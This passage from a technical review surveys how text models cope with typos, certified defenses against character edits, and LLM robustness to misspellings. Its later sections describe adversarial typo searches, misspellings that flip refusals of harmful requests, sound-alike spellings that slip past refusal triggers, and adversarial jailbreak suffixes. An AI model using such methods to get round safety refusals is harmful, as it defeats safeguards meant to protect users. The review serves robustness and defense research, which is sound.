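Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly refines these designs. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter variant of H-Net that scored 39.7% on HellaSwag with the text in capitals, compared with 29.6% for a tokenized Llama 3.2 model. The variant also did better than the original H-Net on nearly every kind of noise. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports an average of 29.00% over clean text and five kinds of noise, against 27.73% for a transformer, but both scores are too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show much.

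*Bolmo* (2025) converts a tokenized model, Olmo 3, into a byte-level one with 7 billion parameters. It outperformed earlier public byte-level models in every category tested and answered questions about the letters in words far better than Olmo 3 did. Skill at spelling does not guarantee robustness to typos. The Byte Latent Transformer spelled words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for Llama 3, but it led by only 4.4 points when letters were dropped from the text.

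For realistic errors, the cleanest comparison comes from the 14 *TokSuite* models, which differ only in their tokenizers. One of them uses ByT5's byte-level tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues found that this model lost 4% of its accuracy on English text with spelling mistakes, while the average loss was 11%. With typos, scanning errors and other noise in English, it lost 14%, compared with an average of 15%. Its advantage was larger in the other four languages, where it lost 18% and the average was 21%. The byte-level model had trained on less text, because all the models processed the same number of tokens, but further experiments suggested that this did not explain the differences in robustness.

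The model most robust to English noise, with a loss of 10%, used the TokenMonster tokenizer, which has 32,000 word pieces. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it does well because it limits how many token sequences can stand for the same word.

Reading bytes gave no protection against decorative characters such as letters in circles. The byte-level model lost 53% of its accuracy on these, the same as the average loss. UTF-8 stores "ⓐ" as three bytes, none of which is the byte for "a". The model whose tokenizer applies NFKC normalization lost only 11%.

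### Why chosen edits reverse the ranking

All these tests apply noise without regard to its effect on the model. When Pruthi and colleagues let an attacker choose one edit per film review, the classifier that processed characters fell from 70.3% to 32.6%, while the one with a fixed word list fell only from 79.2% to 58.6%. Their results for each kind of edit show why:

| One chosen edit | Word-level classifier | Character-level classifier |
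|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 70.3% |
| Swap | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Drop | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Neighboring key | 60.2% | 40.8% |
| Add | 60.0% | 33.8% |

The word-level scores under attack differ by at most about 4 points, because most misspellings become the same placeholder. The character-level classifier receives a different input for each misspelling, and its accuracy is 20 points lower when the attacker can add letters than when the attacker can only swap them.

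A made-up example shows how a model can be better on average and worse against an attacker. Suppose each review has ten words and each word has 200 misspellings:

- A word-level model fails on 30% of reviews if one particular word is missing. A random typo hits that word one time in ten, so it causes an error in 3% of cases. An attacker succeeds on 30% of reviews.
- A byte-level model copes with 99% of the misspellings in every review. A random typo causes an error in 1% of cases. But each review has 2,000 misspellings, 20 of which work, so an attacker who can try them all succeeds every time.

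The byte-level model makes a third as many errors on accidental typos, yet its robust accuracy is zero. Real failures are less evenly spread because some reviews are harder to misclassify than others, but the two measurements can still disagree in this way and both be correct.

The 2019 result may not apply to current models. The character-level classifier was a small network trained on only a few thousand film reviews, and even on clean text it was less accurate than the word-level classifier and BERT. A model trained on trillions of bytes may be fooled by far fewer misspellings. However, BERT was also pre-trained, and a single edit lowered its accuracy by 44.5 points.

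### Adaptive attacks on recent byte-level models

Nobody seems to have published a test of the Byte Latent Transformer, H-Net or their successors against an adaptive attacker. Xue and colleagues present their unseen noise as relevant to adversarial misspellings, and Hwang and colleagues call their noisy texts adversarial, but both groups changed the text by fixed rules or at random. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked BERT and Llama 2, which both use word pieces.

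Such a test would need no new method, because Charmer uses only a model's output scores and could search for edits against a byte-level classifier as it did against BERT. Gradients may help the attacker more here than with word pieces, because replacing one English letter with another leaves the number of bytes unchanged. HotFlip used gradients this way against character-level classifiers in 2017. In models that group bytes, a replacement can move the group boundaries, which would make the gradient's estimate of an edit's effect less reliable.

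Until someone runs that test, a byte-level model that faces deliberate misspellings needs a further defense. Pruthi and colleagues' character-level classifier scored 32.6% against one chosen edit, and adding the neutral version of their spelling corrector in front raised this to 55.2% with no loss on clean text. The corrector protects the classifier by turning many misspellings into the same input, which removes some of the detail that character-level models are designed to use.

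## Provable guarantees against a limited number of edits

A certificate is a proof about one classifier and one text. For a text x and a number r, called the certified radius, it states that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within r edits of x

If a spam message has a radius of 2, no two edits can change the label the model gives it. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the defense and the proof, but it does not cover a third edit.

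A deployed classifier may receive texts that have already been edited. The certificate still helps, because edit distance is the same in both directions. If the received text has a certified radius of 2 and an attacker made at most two edits to the original, the original would have received the same label. That label may be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only correctly labeled texts.

Robust encodings make it possible to compute robust accuracy exactly, but only for typos that don't change a word's first or last letter or the spaces between words. Randomized deletion and Lipschitz bounds cover edits anywhere in the text but give only a lower bound on robust accuracy. Interval bound propagation, an older method, also gives only a lower bound.

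### Interval bound propagation

This method replaces each number inside a network with a range that is certain to contain it. Suppose one unit computes 2a − b + 1, and the allowed edits can put a anywhere from 0 to 1 and b from 1 to 2. The result is smallest when a = 0 and b = 2, and largest when a = 1 and b = 1, so its range is [−1, 2]. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so the range becomes [0, 2].

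Applying these rules layer by layer gives a range for each label's score. If the bottom of the predicted label's range is above the top of every other label's range, no allowed edit can change the prediction.

The ranges also provide a training loss, computed from the lower bound on the correct label's score and the upper bounds on all the others, as if these worst values occurred together. This loss is therefore never lower than the loss on the most damaging edit.

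The method is hard to apply to text for two reasons. First, each range belongs to a fixed position, and inserting or deleting a character shifts all the later ones, so researchers applied the method only to replacements. Second, if any character may replace any other, the range at each position must include the whole alphabet. Together, the ranges then include every text of the same length, even though the attacker may change only one character.

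Po-Sen Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, avoided the second difficulty by forming the ranges later in the network. They ran every one-edit variant through the early layers, up to and including the layer that pools all positions into one vector, and took the ranges from the results. They then enlarged these ranges to cover more edits. This was practical because their attacker could only replace letters with those on neighboring keys, which gave at most 206 one-edit variants for a film review in SST-2 and 722 for a news text in AG-News. If the attacker can insert, delete or replace any character, these maximums rise to 33,742 and 85,686.

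The ranges also get looser with depth, because the rules don't account for how numbers depend on each other. For example, one layer might turn a and b into u = a + b and v = a − b, and the next might recover a and b by computing (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2. If a and b are both between 0 and 1, u lies between 0 and 2 and v between −1 and 1. The rules then place (u + v)/2 between −0.5 and 1.5, which is twice the true width, because they combine the largest u with the largest v even though no a and b produce both. Five such pairs of layers would make the range 32 times too wide. Training on the bounds can keep the ranges narrower, but it restricts what the network can learn.

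### Voting over randomly shortened copies

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that doesn't depend on the network's layers. A program makes many copies of the input, deletes each element of each copy with a fixed probability p, and has an ordinary classifier label what remains. The most common label becomes the final prediction. The technique belongs to a family called randomized smoothing. SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks, also combines the results from randomly altered copies.

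The certified radius follows from the chance that the deletions happen to remove everything the attacker changed:

1. Let μ be the probability that a random copy of the original x gets the label y.
2. Suppose an attacker replaces r elements, which gives x′. The chance that a copy loses all r of them is p^r.
3. In that case, x and x′ leave exactly the same remainders with the same probabilities, so the labels are the same too.
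4. All the other copies of x have a combined probability of 1 − p^r. In the worst case, every one of them had the label y, and none of the corresponding copies of x′ does.
5. The probability of y for the edited text is therefore at least μ − (1 − p^r).

With two labels, y still wins if this is at least ½. Solving for r gives

r = log(3/2 − μ) / log p, rounded down

An attacker's insertions and deletions never lower the bound more than replacements do. The same radius therefore covers all three kinds of edit, even though the defense itself only deletes.

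With a deletion rate of 99% and a unanimous vote (μ = 1), the formula gives log 0.5 / log 0.99 = 68.97, which rounds down to a radius of 68, the largest possible at this rate. If only 90% of the copies agree, the radius falls to 50.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the elements are the bytes of Windows programs. The table compares the highest radius the formula allows with the median they measured on one of their two test sets. Accuracy on that test set was 98.9% without deletion.

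| Deletion rate | Highest possible radius | Median radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

At least half of the files must therefore have had a nearly unanimous vote. The last two medians fall slightly short because nobody can compute μ exactly for a long file. The program instead uses a cautious lower limit estimated from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

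Whether a detector can work with 1% of a file depends on the data. On the second test set, accuracy at the same deletion rate was 86.9%, compared with 98.9% without deletion. These programs are also very long, and few texts have as many characters to lose. The median radius of 68 bytes covered a median of only 0.026% of a file.

### From bytes to words

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, adapted the method to text and to more than two labels. With several labels, the winner can lose up to 1 − p^r while the runner-up gains as much, so the gap between them has to be at least twice that. If μ is the winner's probability and μ′ the runner-up's, the radius becomes

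r = log(1 − (μ − μ′)/2) / log p, rounded down

Their program deletes whole words, and the classifier is RoBERTa, which they trained further on shortened texts. They tried deletion rates of 80%, 90% and 95% and highlighted the best for each test:

| Test | Average words | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy, before → after | Median radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% → 93.3% | 2 |
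| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% → 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% → 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% → 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% → 92.1% | 8 |

The median radius is 2 for the film reviews and 6 for the emails, although the texts are about equally long and had the same deletion rate. Huang and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a review may depend on a single adjective or a "not", which random deletion often removes. By contrast, signs of spam tend to occur throughout a message. For some reviews, a large radius would be undesirable, because replacing one word can reverse the verdict and therefore the correct label.

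These radii count words, and one character edit can change more than one of them:

- Changing a letter in "charming" replaces one word, which is one edit.
- Adding a space to make "ch arming" replaces one word and inserts another, which is two.
- Removing the space from "the movie" replaces one word and deletes the other, which is also two.

A single-character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so a radius of r word edits covers at least r/2 character edits of any kind, rounded down. If the attacker leaves the spaces alone, it covers any number of misspellings in up to r words. The same radius measured in the model's subword tokens would cover fewer typos, because one typo can change several tokens.

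The same method could delete single characters, and the radius would then count character edits directly. Huang and colleagues mention this option but tested only word deletion. Deleting characters would probably work less well, because people can often guess an article's topic from a fifth of its words but can hardly do so from a fifth of its letters.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. The classifier must run 5,000 times for each text, on 1,000 shortened copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate the radius. Each run takes somewhat less computation than usual because the copies are short. A similar method that masks words instead of deleting them took about three times as long, and it covers only replacements.

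Voting also helped against an ordinary attack that was not limited to r edits. DeepWordBug's character edits left plain RoBERTa with 43.5% accuracy on AG-News and 78.5% on LUN. Voting with a 90% deletion rate raised these to 56.9% and 93.3%. These results are less secure than the certificates because an attack counted as failed if it had not succeeded within ten minutes, and it could make fewer queries in that time when each one required a vote over 100 copies.

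### Longer texts and cheaper certificates

A fixed deletion rate suits some texts better than others, since a long article can lose a larger share of its words. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with length. For a text of n words, it is

1 − k/n, but never below a chosen minimum

so about k words remain on average. If k is 23 and the minimum is 90%, a text of 230 words loses 90% of its words and a text of 460 loses 95%. Under the fixed-rate formula, this would raise the highest possible radius from 6 to 13. The actual proof is more complicated because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate.

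On four kinds of text, including film reviews and spam, the average certified radius rose by more than 50%, and clean accuracy was at most 2% lower than with earlier methods. The gains were largest for long texts and small for texts of below-average length, which get the minimum rate.

A weaker guarantee can require less computation. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) run the compute-intensive certificate only on a few hundred sample texts in advance and use the results to set a confidence threshold. For each new text, the classifier labels one noisy copy, and the program approves the text if the confidence is above the threshold. Including the 50 runs that choose the label, each new text takes 51 runs instead of thousands.

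The threshold limits how often the program approves a text whose label an attacker has changed, to an average of 5% of all texts in the tests, but it guarantees nothing about any particular text. On AG-News, the full CERT-ED certificate covered one token edit for 84.7% of texts with a correct label, two for 75.2% and three for 60.3%. The version that needs less computation covered only insertions and reached 66.3%, 43.6% and 23.5%.

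The average also applies only if the original texts resemble the samples. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control which texts arrive. A spammer writes the whole message, so the method is better suited to checking a large collection of texts the attacker didn't write than to filtering spam.

Certificates also exist for large language models, but they may count a different kind of change. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, counts the positions where the words differ. An added space changes the number of words, so such a certificate does not cover it.

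### Limiting how far one edit can move the output

LipsLev, the method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025), needs only one run of the classifier to certify each text. It uses a Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input (here, one character edit).

Let g be the margin between the predicted label's score and another label's score, and suppose one edit can change g by at most G. Then r edits can change it by at most rG, so the other label's score can't overtake the predicted label's while rG is less than g. The certified radius is the smallest value of g/G across the other labels, rounded down.

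To find G, LipsLev multiplies the limits for the separate parts of the network:

- Character vectors: a replacement changes the input by the distance between two vectors, and an insertion or deletion by the length of one. The limit is the largest of all these values.
- Convolutional layer: a filter processes q neighboring characters at a time as it moves along the text. Each character therefore enters q different results with different weights, and the limit is the sum of the sizes of these q sets of weights.
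- Final layer: the limit is the size of the difference between the two labels' weights.

The steps in between, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, cannot increase the difference. An inserted character shifts the later vectors, but LipsLev measures change with a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors, which realigns the unchanged parts. If the three limits are 2, 3 and 0.5, then G = 3, and a margin of 7 gives a radius of 2.

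Ordinary training makes G far too large. One network trained this way on SST-2 had a clean accuracy of 87.2%, but its G was about 129 and its certified accuracy was zero. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's limit during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. This raised certified accuracy at one edit to 7.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 66.6%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on G to the loss. A weak penalty left almost nothing certified. In one version, the strongest penalty produced 56.2% clean and 55.7% certified accuracy, about the same as always giving the same answer, which scores 55.7%.

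### How close the bounds come

When only one edit is allowed, a program can try every variant of a text, which shows how much robustness the proofs fail to certify. The table shows results for a LipsLev network with 74.80% clean accuracy on AG-News.

| Measurement | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack by Charmer | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Robust accuracy, trying every variant | 62.07% | too slow |
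| Certified by interval bounds | 29.10% | not possible |
| Certified by LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |

Charmer's shortcuts barely changed the result here, which is within 0.13 points of the exact one. LipsLev certified fewer than two thirds of the texts that were robust to one edit. For two edits, the true robust accuracy is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

The comparison with LipsLev is somewhat unfair to interval bounds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended interval bounds to insertions and deletions, but tested them on networks trained for LipsLev because training with interval bounds would have taken too long with so many variants of each text. Even so, on one set of IMDB networks, interval bounds certified 61.5% of reviews against one edit, while LipsLev certified 31.4%.

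LipsLev's clear advantage is speed. On AG-News, it took 0.0097 seconds per text, while interval bounds took 31.54 seconds, about 3,250 times as long. Trying every variant, which gives the exact answer, took 29.12 seconds, less than interval bounds. The paper describes LipsLev as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than both methods, but the times it lists make LipsLev about 900 to 165,000 times as fast, or roughly three to five orders of magnitude.

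Longer texts were easier to certify. AG-News texts certified against one edit averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for uncertified texts. On Fake-News, a collection of much longer articles, the best LipsLev network certified 91.3% against one edit and 75.3% against two, although that test used only 50 articles.

LipsLev does not cover transformers, for three reasons:

- No one has a bound for how far one character edit can change a tokenizer's output.
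- Without a tokenizer, transformers have done poorly on some character-level classification tasks.
- In standard attention, the layer that lets each position draw on the others, the possible change in output per unit of input has no upper limit.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes LipsLev in its discussion of language models. No one seems to have extended LipsLev to transformers.

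### Choosing between the three methods

| | Interval bounds | Randomized deletion (CERT-ED) | LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits covered | Replacements from a short list | Any edits to words | Any edits to characters |
| Classifier | Small convolutional network | Any, trained on shortened texts | Convolutional network with normalized layers |
| Guarantee | Certain | With 95% confidence | Certain |
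| Clean accuracy on AG-News | Not comparable | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| Cost per text | One partial run per variant | 5,000 runs | One run |

A rough comparison of certified accuracy requires converting the word radii into character edits. One character edit, including an edit to a space, is equivalent to at most two word edits. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 75.2% for CERT-ED at two token edits and 38.2% at four. If their tokens are words, as in the original experiments, CERT-ED certifies at least 75.2% of AG-News texts against one character edit and at least 38.2% against two. LipsLev certifies 38.80% against one and 13.93% against two.

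Much of this difference probably comes from the classifiers, since RoBERTa was pretrained on a huge amount of text before its training on AG-News and the LipsLev network was not. But being able to use a pretrained model is an advantage of randomized deletion. LipsLev makes sense when running a classifier thousands of times per text is infeasible and much lower accuracy is acceptable.

LipsLev and CERT-ED cover edits anywhere in a text, but this greatly weakens their guarantees. On SST-2, LipsLev certified at most 18.7% of reviews against a single edit, while robust encodings, whose guarantee covers only changes to inner letters, reached 80.7% with an edit in every word. LipsLev and CERT-ED also lose their guarantees when an attacker makes more edits than the radius allows, which a spammer can easily do.

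## How large language models cope with typos and scrambled words

Most of the defenses so far protect classifiers that are small by current standards. Large language models have learned from vast amounts of web text, including typos. People often give them messy input with no added defense, and the models read much of it well. This doesn't show that they can also withstand typos chosen to mislead them, and recent work offers much less evidence that they can.

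### Keyboard typos in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates how people mistype on their own language's keyboard. For each typo, it takes these steps:

1. Pick a word at random, with a chance proportional to the square root of its length. A nine-letter word is thus 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one.
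2. Pick a position, favoring the middle and end of the word.
3. Replace the letter with a neighboring key, add a letter, drop one, or swap two. Swaps are limited to letters that a touch typist types with different hands.

MulTypo leaves numbers alone, since changing them could change the right answer. Native speakers of most of the languages found its typos more natural than random edits that ignore the keyboard. English speakers accepted an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences with MulTypo's typos, compared with 4.8 with random edits. Arabic was the only language without a significant difference in MulTypo's favor.

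Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as they did without typos, but their score on questions about a passage fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Math scores fell further as typos increased, probably because one misread detail can spoil every later step.

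One typo in ten words is a high rate, and the kind of typo also matters. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's scores on math problems containing errors from three sources.

| Typos per 100 words | Random edits | Errors from Wikipedia | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 40 | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| 70 | 12.0% | 16.4% | 38.8% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training data contained similar ones. If so, tests with random letters overstate the harm from ordinary typos. The Wikipedia errors are harder partly because some replace a word with one that has a different meaning.

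Typos usually lowered the scores of larger models less, but not always. At one typo per ten words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* also found that larger models held up better as typos affected more tokens, though their accuracy still fell.

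Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text without making the models more robust. In many cases, the tuned models lost at least as many points as the untuned ones, though a model with a higher score also has more points to lose. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't reduce the loss either.

Results in English can also fail to predict results in other languages. At the same typo rate, the Gemma models' scores fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian, but only 1.5% in German and not at all in English. A shortage of training text could explain the drop in Bengali but is unlikely to explain the one in Russian. The Qwen models' scores fell by 17.5% in Bengali but slightly less in Russian than in English, so the pattern also depends on the model.

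### Heavy typos, shuffled letters and invisible characters

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, made much larger changes to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They altered the text in three ways:

- Typos: each affected word gets a dropped letter, a replacement, a swap and an added letter, so "world" may become "w0adl".
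- Shuffling: all the letters of a word change places, including the first and last.
- Invisible characters: one to three follow every visible character. They are variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of a symbol.

| Model | Clean | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in all words | All words shuffled | One invisible character | Three invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
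| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 74.8% | 16.0% | 90.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 50.3% | 3.3% | 71.6% | 66.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 48.2% | 1.1% | 40.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 62.5% | 6.9% | 35.8% | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0% | 17.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

These models and people have trouble with different changes. A person can barely read a text in which the letters of every word are shuffled, yet DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only 4 points. Invisible characters don't affect a human reader, but they left Llama 3.1 with 10% accuracy. Typos did the most damage, presumably because they destroy letters, whereas shuffling only moves them.

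The models may have done better because they had seen the problems before. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model could recognize a problem from a few intact words. Zhao and colleagues repeated their own test on competition problems from 2025 and 2026, which are less likely to be in the training data, and again found that accuracy generally fell as keyboard typos increased.

### Why broken tokens are only part of the problem

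Typos split words into unfamiliar tokens. To test how much harm this does by itself, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models correctly spelled problems but made every character its own token. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4% for Qwen3-30B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama 3.1. Splitting each word at one random point lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in both models. So on this task, the wrong or extra characters cause most of the accuracy loss from typos.

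How text is split into tokens still matters when a token mixes text with noise. When Zhuo and colleagues added one visible "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they added two. The tokenizer had often merged a single "A" with the letter next to it. Once the researchers forced each character into its own token, adding one "A" was no longer more harmful than adding two.

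The models don't seem to filter out noise by a fixed rule. Drawing the invisible characters from a larger set made them more harmful, and so did putting an irrelevant introduction before the problem. With one invisible character after each visible one, the longest introduction cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%. For shuffled words, Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the way the model encodes positions keeps nearby letters close together, letting the model treat them as a group, but they didn't test this directly.

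### Typing errors in Korean and Japanese

Korean combines two or more letters, called jamo, into one block per syllable. The block "감", for example, contains ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ. Each key types a single letter, so a typo can change part of a block. Dropping the last letter gives "가", another valid syllable, while swapping letters can leave some of them outside any block. A program that only moves or deletes whole blocks doesn't produce these errors.

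Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added typos in jamo, the letters that make up Korean syllables, to 35,030 four-choice exam questions. With up to a quarter of the syllables affected, the accuracy of EXAONE 7.8B, a Korean-English model, fell by as much as 10.0 points from 47.2%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The 2.4B version lost less accuracy when letters changed places.

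Missing spaces, however, lowered scores by at most 0.3 points on average in any of the four models. Lee and Lee also examined a large collection of real Korean errors and found that 43.5% of the keyboard errors involved a missing space. A typical user's typos are therefore less harmful than the results for jamo errors alone suggest.

People usually type Japanese by spelling the sound of a word in Latin letters, which a program converts into Japanese characters. Typing two letters in the wrong order turns "sanka" ("participation") into "sanak", which the program may convert into the meaningless "三亜k". The program can also choose the wrong word when two sound alike, since "sanka" can also mean "oxidation".

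Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested how mistyped keys and mistaken homophones affect 11 models on 384 questions. Average accuracy was 60.9% on clean text. Swapped keys lowered it by 4.7 points and wrong keys by 6.7, but mistaken homophones lowered it by only 0.4. In one question, "original sin" replaced "currently" (both are pronounced "genzai" in Japanese), and a model still answered correctly.

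The 0.4 points may understate the problem, because the program that made these errors used a fixed list of sound-alike words, and many questions may have contained few or none of them.

### Changes in advice and safety behavior

A typo can also change what a model recommends. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways without changing the medical facts. The changes included typos, extra spaces, missing gender markers and dramatic language, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. The researchers compared each model's advice on the original and altered messages, using human-validated answers as a benchmark.

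Four models, including GPT-4, were 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition themselves when the messages were altered, according to Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*. This figure combines all the changes, so typos alone could have a smaller or larger effect.

Refusals are also unstable. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave open models harmful requests with typos or different wording (*Can Typos Cause Harm?*, 2026). Some of these changes made a safe response unsafe, and others did the reverse. The two effects may partly cancel out when typos are accidental, but an attacker who can retry will keep whichever version gets an unsafe response.

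Understanding a misspelled request and refusing it are separate abilities. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) found in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* that sound-alike spellings can break up the words that trigger a refusal while the model still understands the request.

### Asking the model to repair the text

The simplest defense is to have the model correct its own input. Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to write a clean version of each problem before solving it. For invisible characters, they also tried adding one worked example.

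| Change to the problem | No instruction | Told to rewrite | With one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invisible character | 43.4% | 66.0% | 78.8% |
| Two invisible characters | 4.7% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| Three invisible characters | 2.6% | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| 30% of words shuffled | 71.6% | 76.0% | – |
| All words shuffled | 40.7% | 34.5% | – |
| Typos in 30% of words | 48.2% | 48.7% | – |
| Typos in 50% of words | 29.5% | 25.3% | – |

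Rewriting works when the model can already make out most of the text; otherwise, the model may solve the wrong problem. Even the best result for invisible characters is worse than what a simple program could achieve by deleting them, which would restore these problems exactly.

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, studied a similar method called self-denoising, which some jailbreak defenses combine with voting. The attacker changes only the instruction, such as "decide whether this review is positive", and not the review. The defense prompts the model with a warning that the instruction may have been altered and three repaired examples, then asks it to recover the original instruction. One version repeats this until the text stops changing, up to five times.

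The table shows how much of their accuracy Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large lost, averaged over both models and three classification tasks.

| Defense | Character edits | Word substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Self-denoising, once | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Self-denoising, up to five times | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Self-denoising after extra training | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Vote over five rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
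| Replacing words to make the text more predictable | 11.0% | 18.2% |

Repairing the instruction once removed about four fifths of the loss from character edits, and repeating the repair added almost nothing. Extra training helped with word substitutions but not with character edits, plausibly because most of the training examples involved changes to words or whole sentences. The effect on clean instructions was negligible. The added computation is small in this setting because a service can repair a fixed instruction once and reuse it for every review.

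### Extra reasoning only when a typo is likely

Correcting the text first did not work for the Korean typos. Lee and Lee tried a grammar corrector, which fixed simple errors but missed many typos that looked like valid syllables, and sometimes rewrote badly damaged questions with a different meaning. They also tried warning the model about typos, and asking it to reason step by step before answering.

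Reasoning helped most but produces much longer outputs, so they developed a method called TACoT that uses it selectively:

1. Run the question through the model and take the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for the last token.
2. Give this list to a small classifier, trained on 176 other questions and misspelled versions of them, which estimates the probability of a typo.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, ask the model to reason. Otherwise, ask for the answer alone.

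The classifier could detect a kind of error it had not been trained on. When Lee and Lee trained it on three kinds of jamo error and tested it on a fourth, it gave a random misspelled question a higher score than a random clean one in 90.5% to 94.3% of cases, depending on the model. The table shows the four models' average accuracy on clean questions and on questions with jamo errors.

| Method | Clean questions | Questions with jamo errors |
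|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 47.3% | 44.1% |
| Warning about typos | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| Grammar corrector first | 47.3% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning on every question | 51.4% | 47.5% |
| TACoT | 47.5% | 46.6% |

Reasoning raised scores by 4.1 points on clean questions and 3.4 on misspelled ones, so it improved the models in general without reducing the damage from typos. TACoT keeps most of this gain on misspelled questions but almost none of it on clean ones. Its outputs are about 37% shorter on average than with reasoning on every question, though still much longer than direct answers.

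Lee and Lee tested the detector's contribution by comparing TACoT with a version that sent the same number of questions to reasoning but chose them at random. On questions that all four models had answered correctly without typos, TACoT was up to 2.3 points more accurate when typos were frequent, with almost no difference when they were rare.

Warning a model about typos can reduce its accuracy. On Korean math problems without typos, a warning cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 34.0% to 18.0%.

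TACoT needs access to the model's internal numbers, so it works only for someone who runs the model. Its tests used only random typos. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for errors that mislead the model without raising the typo score. They might start by dropping a syllable's last letter, since those errors were the hardest to detect in all four models.

### Typos chosen to mislead

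The clearest evidence on edits chosen by an attacker is from 2024. An attack on Llama 2-Chat 7B by Abad Rocamora and colleagues succeeded more than 93% of the time on each of three classification tasks, including one on film reviews. The same year, *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* described a search for typos that disrupt step-by-step reasoning. The search uses gradients to find the most influential tokens, tries random typos in them, and keeps the version with the highest loss. In one example, "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has" set off a series of mistakes.

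Agrawal and colleagues also searched for damaging edits, and the losses on undefended models were much smaller. But their attacker had to find one misspelled instruction that worked across a whole test set, which is harder than finding a new misspelling for each text. They also didn't search for edits that would survive self-denoising, so the small losses with that defense may be larger against an adaptive attacker.

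There seems to be no published test of this kind on a large language model from 2025 or 2026. The good results with shuffled words are no substitute for one, because nobody chose the shuffles to cause errors. Newer models may well be harder to mislead. Chat services may also be harder to attack, because Charmer needs the model's score for each label and they may return only text.

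## Randomly changing characters in a prompt to stop jailbreaks

The defenses so far try to undo an attacker's character edits or make them harmless. To counter some jailbreaks, the defender instead changes characters in the prompt at random. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. One common kind appends an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent gibberish found by automated search.

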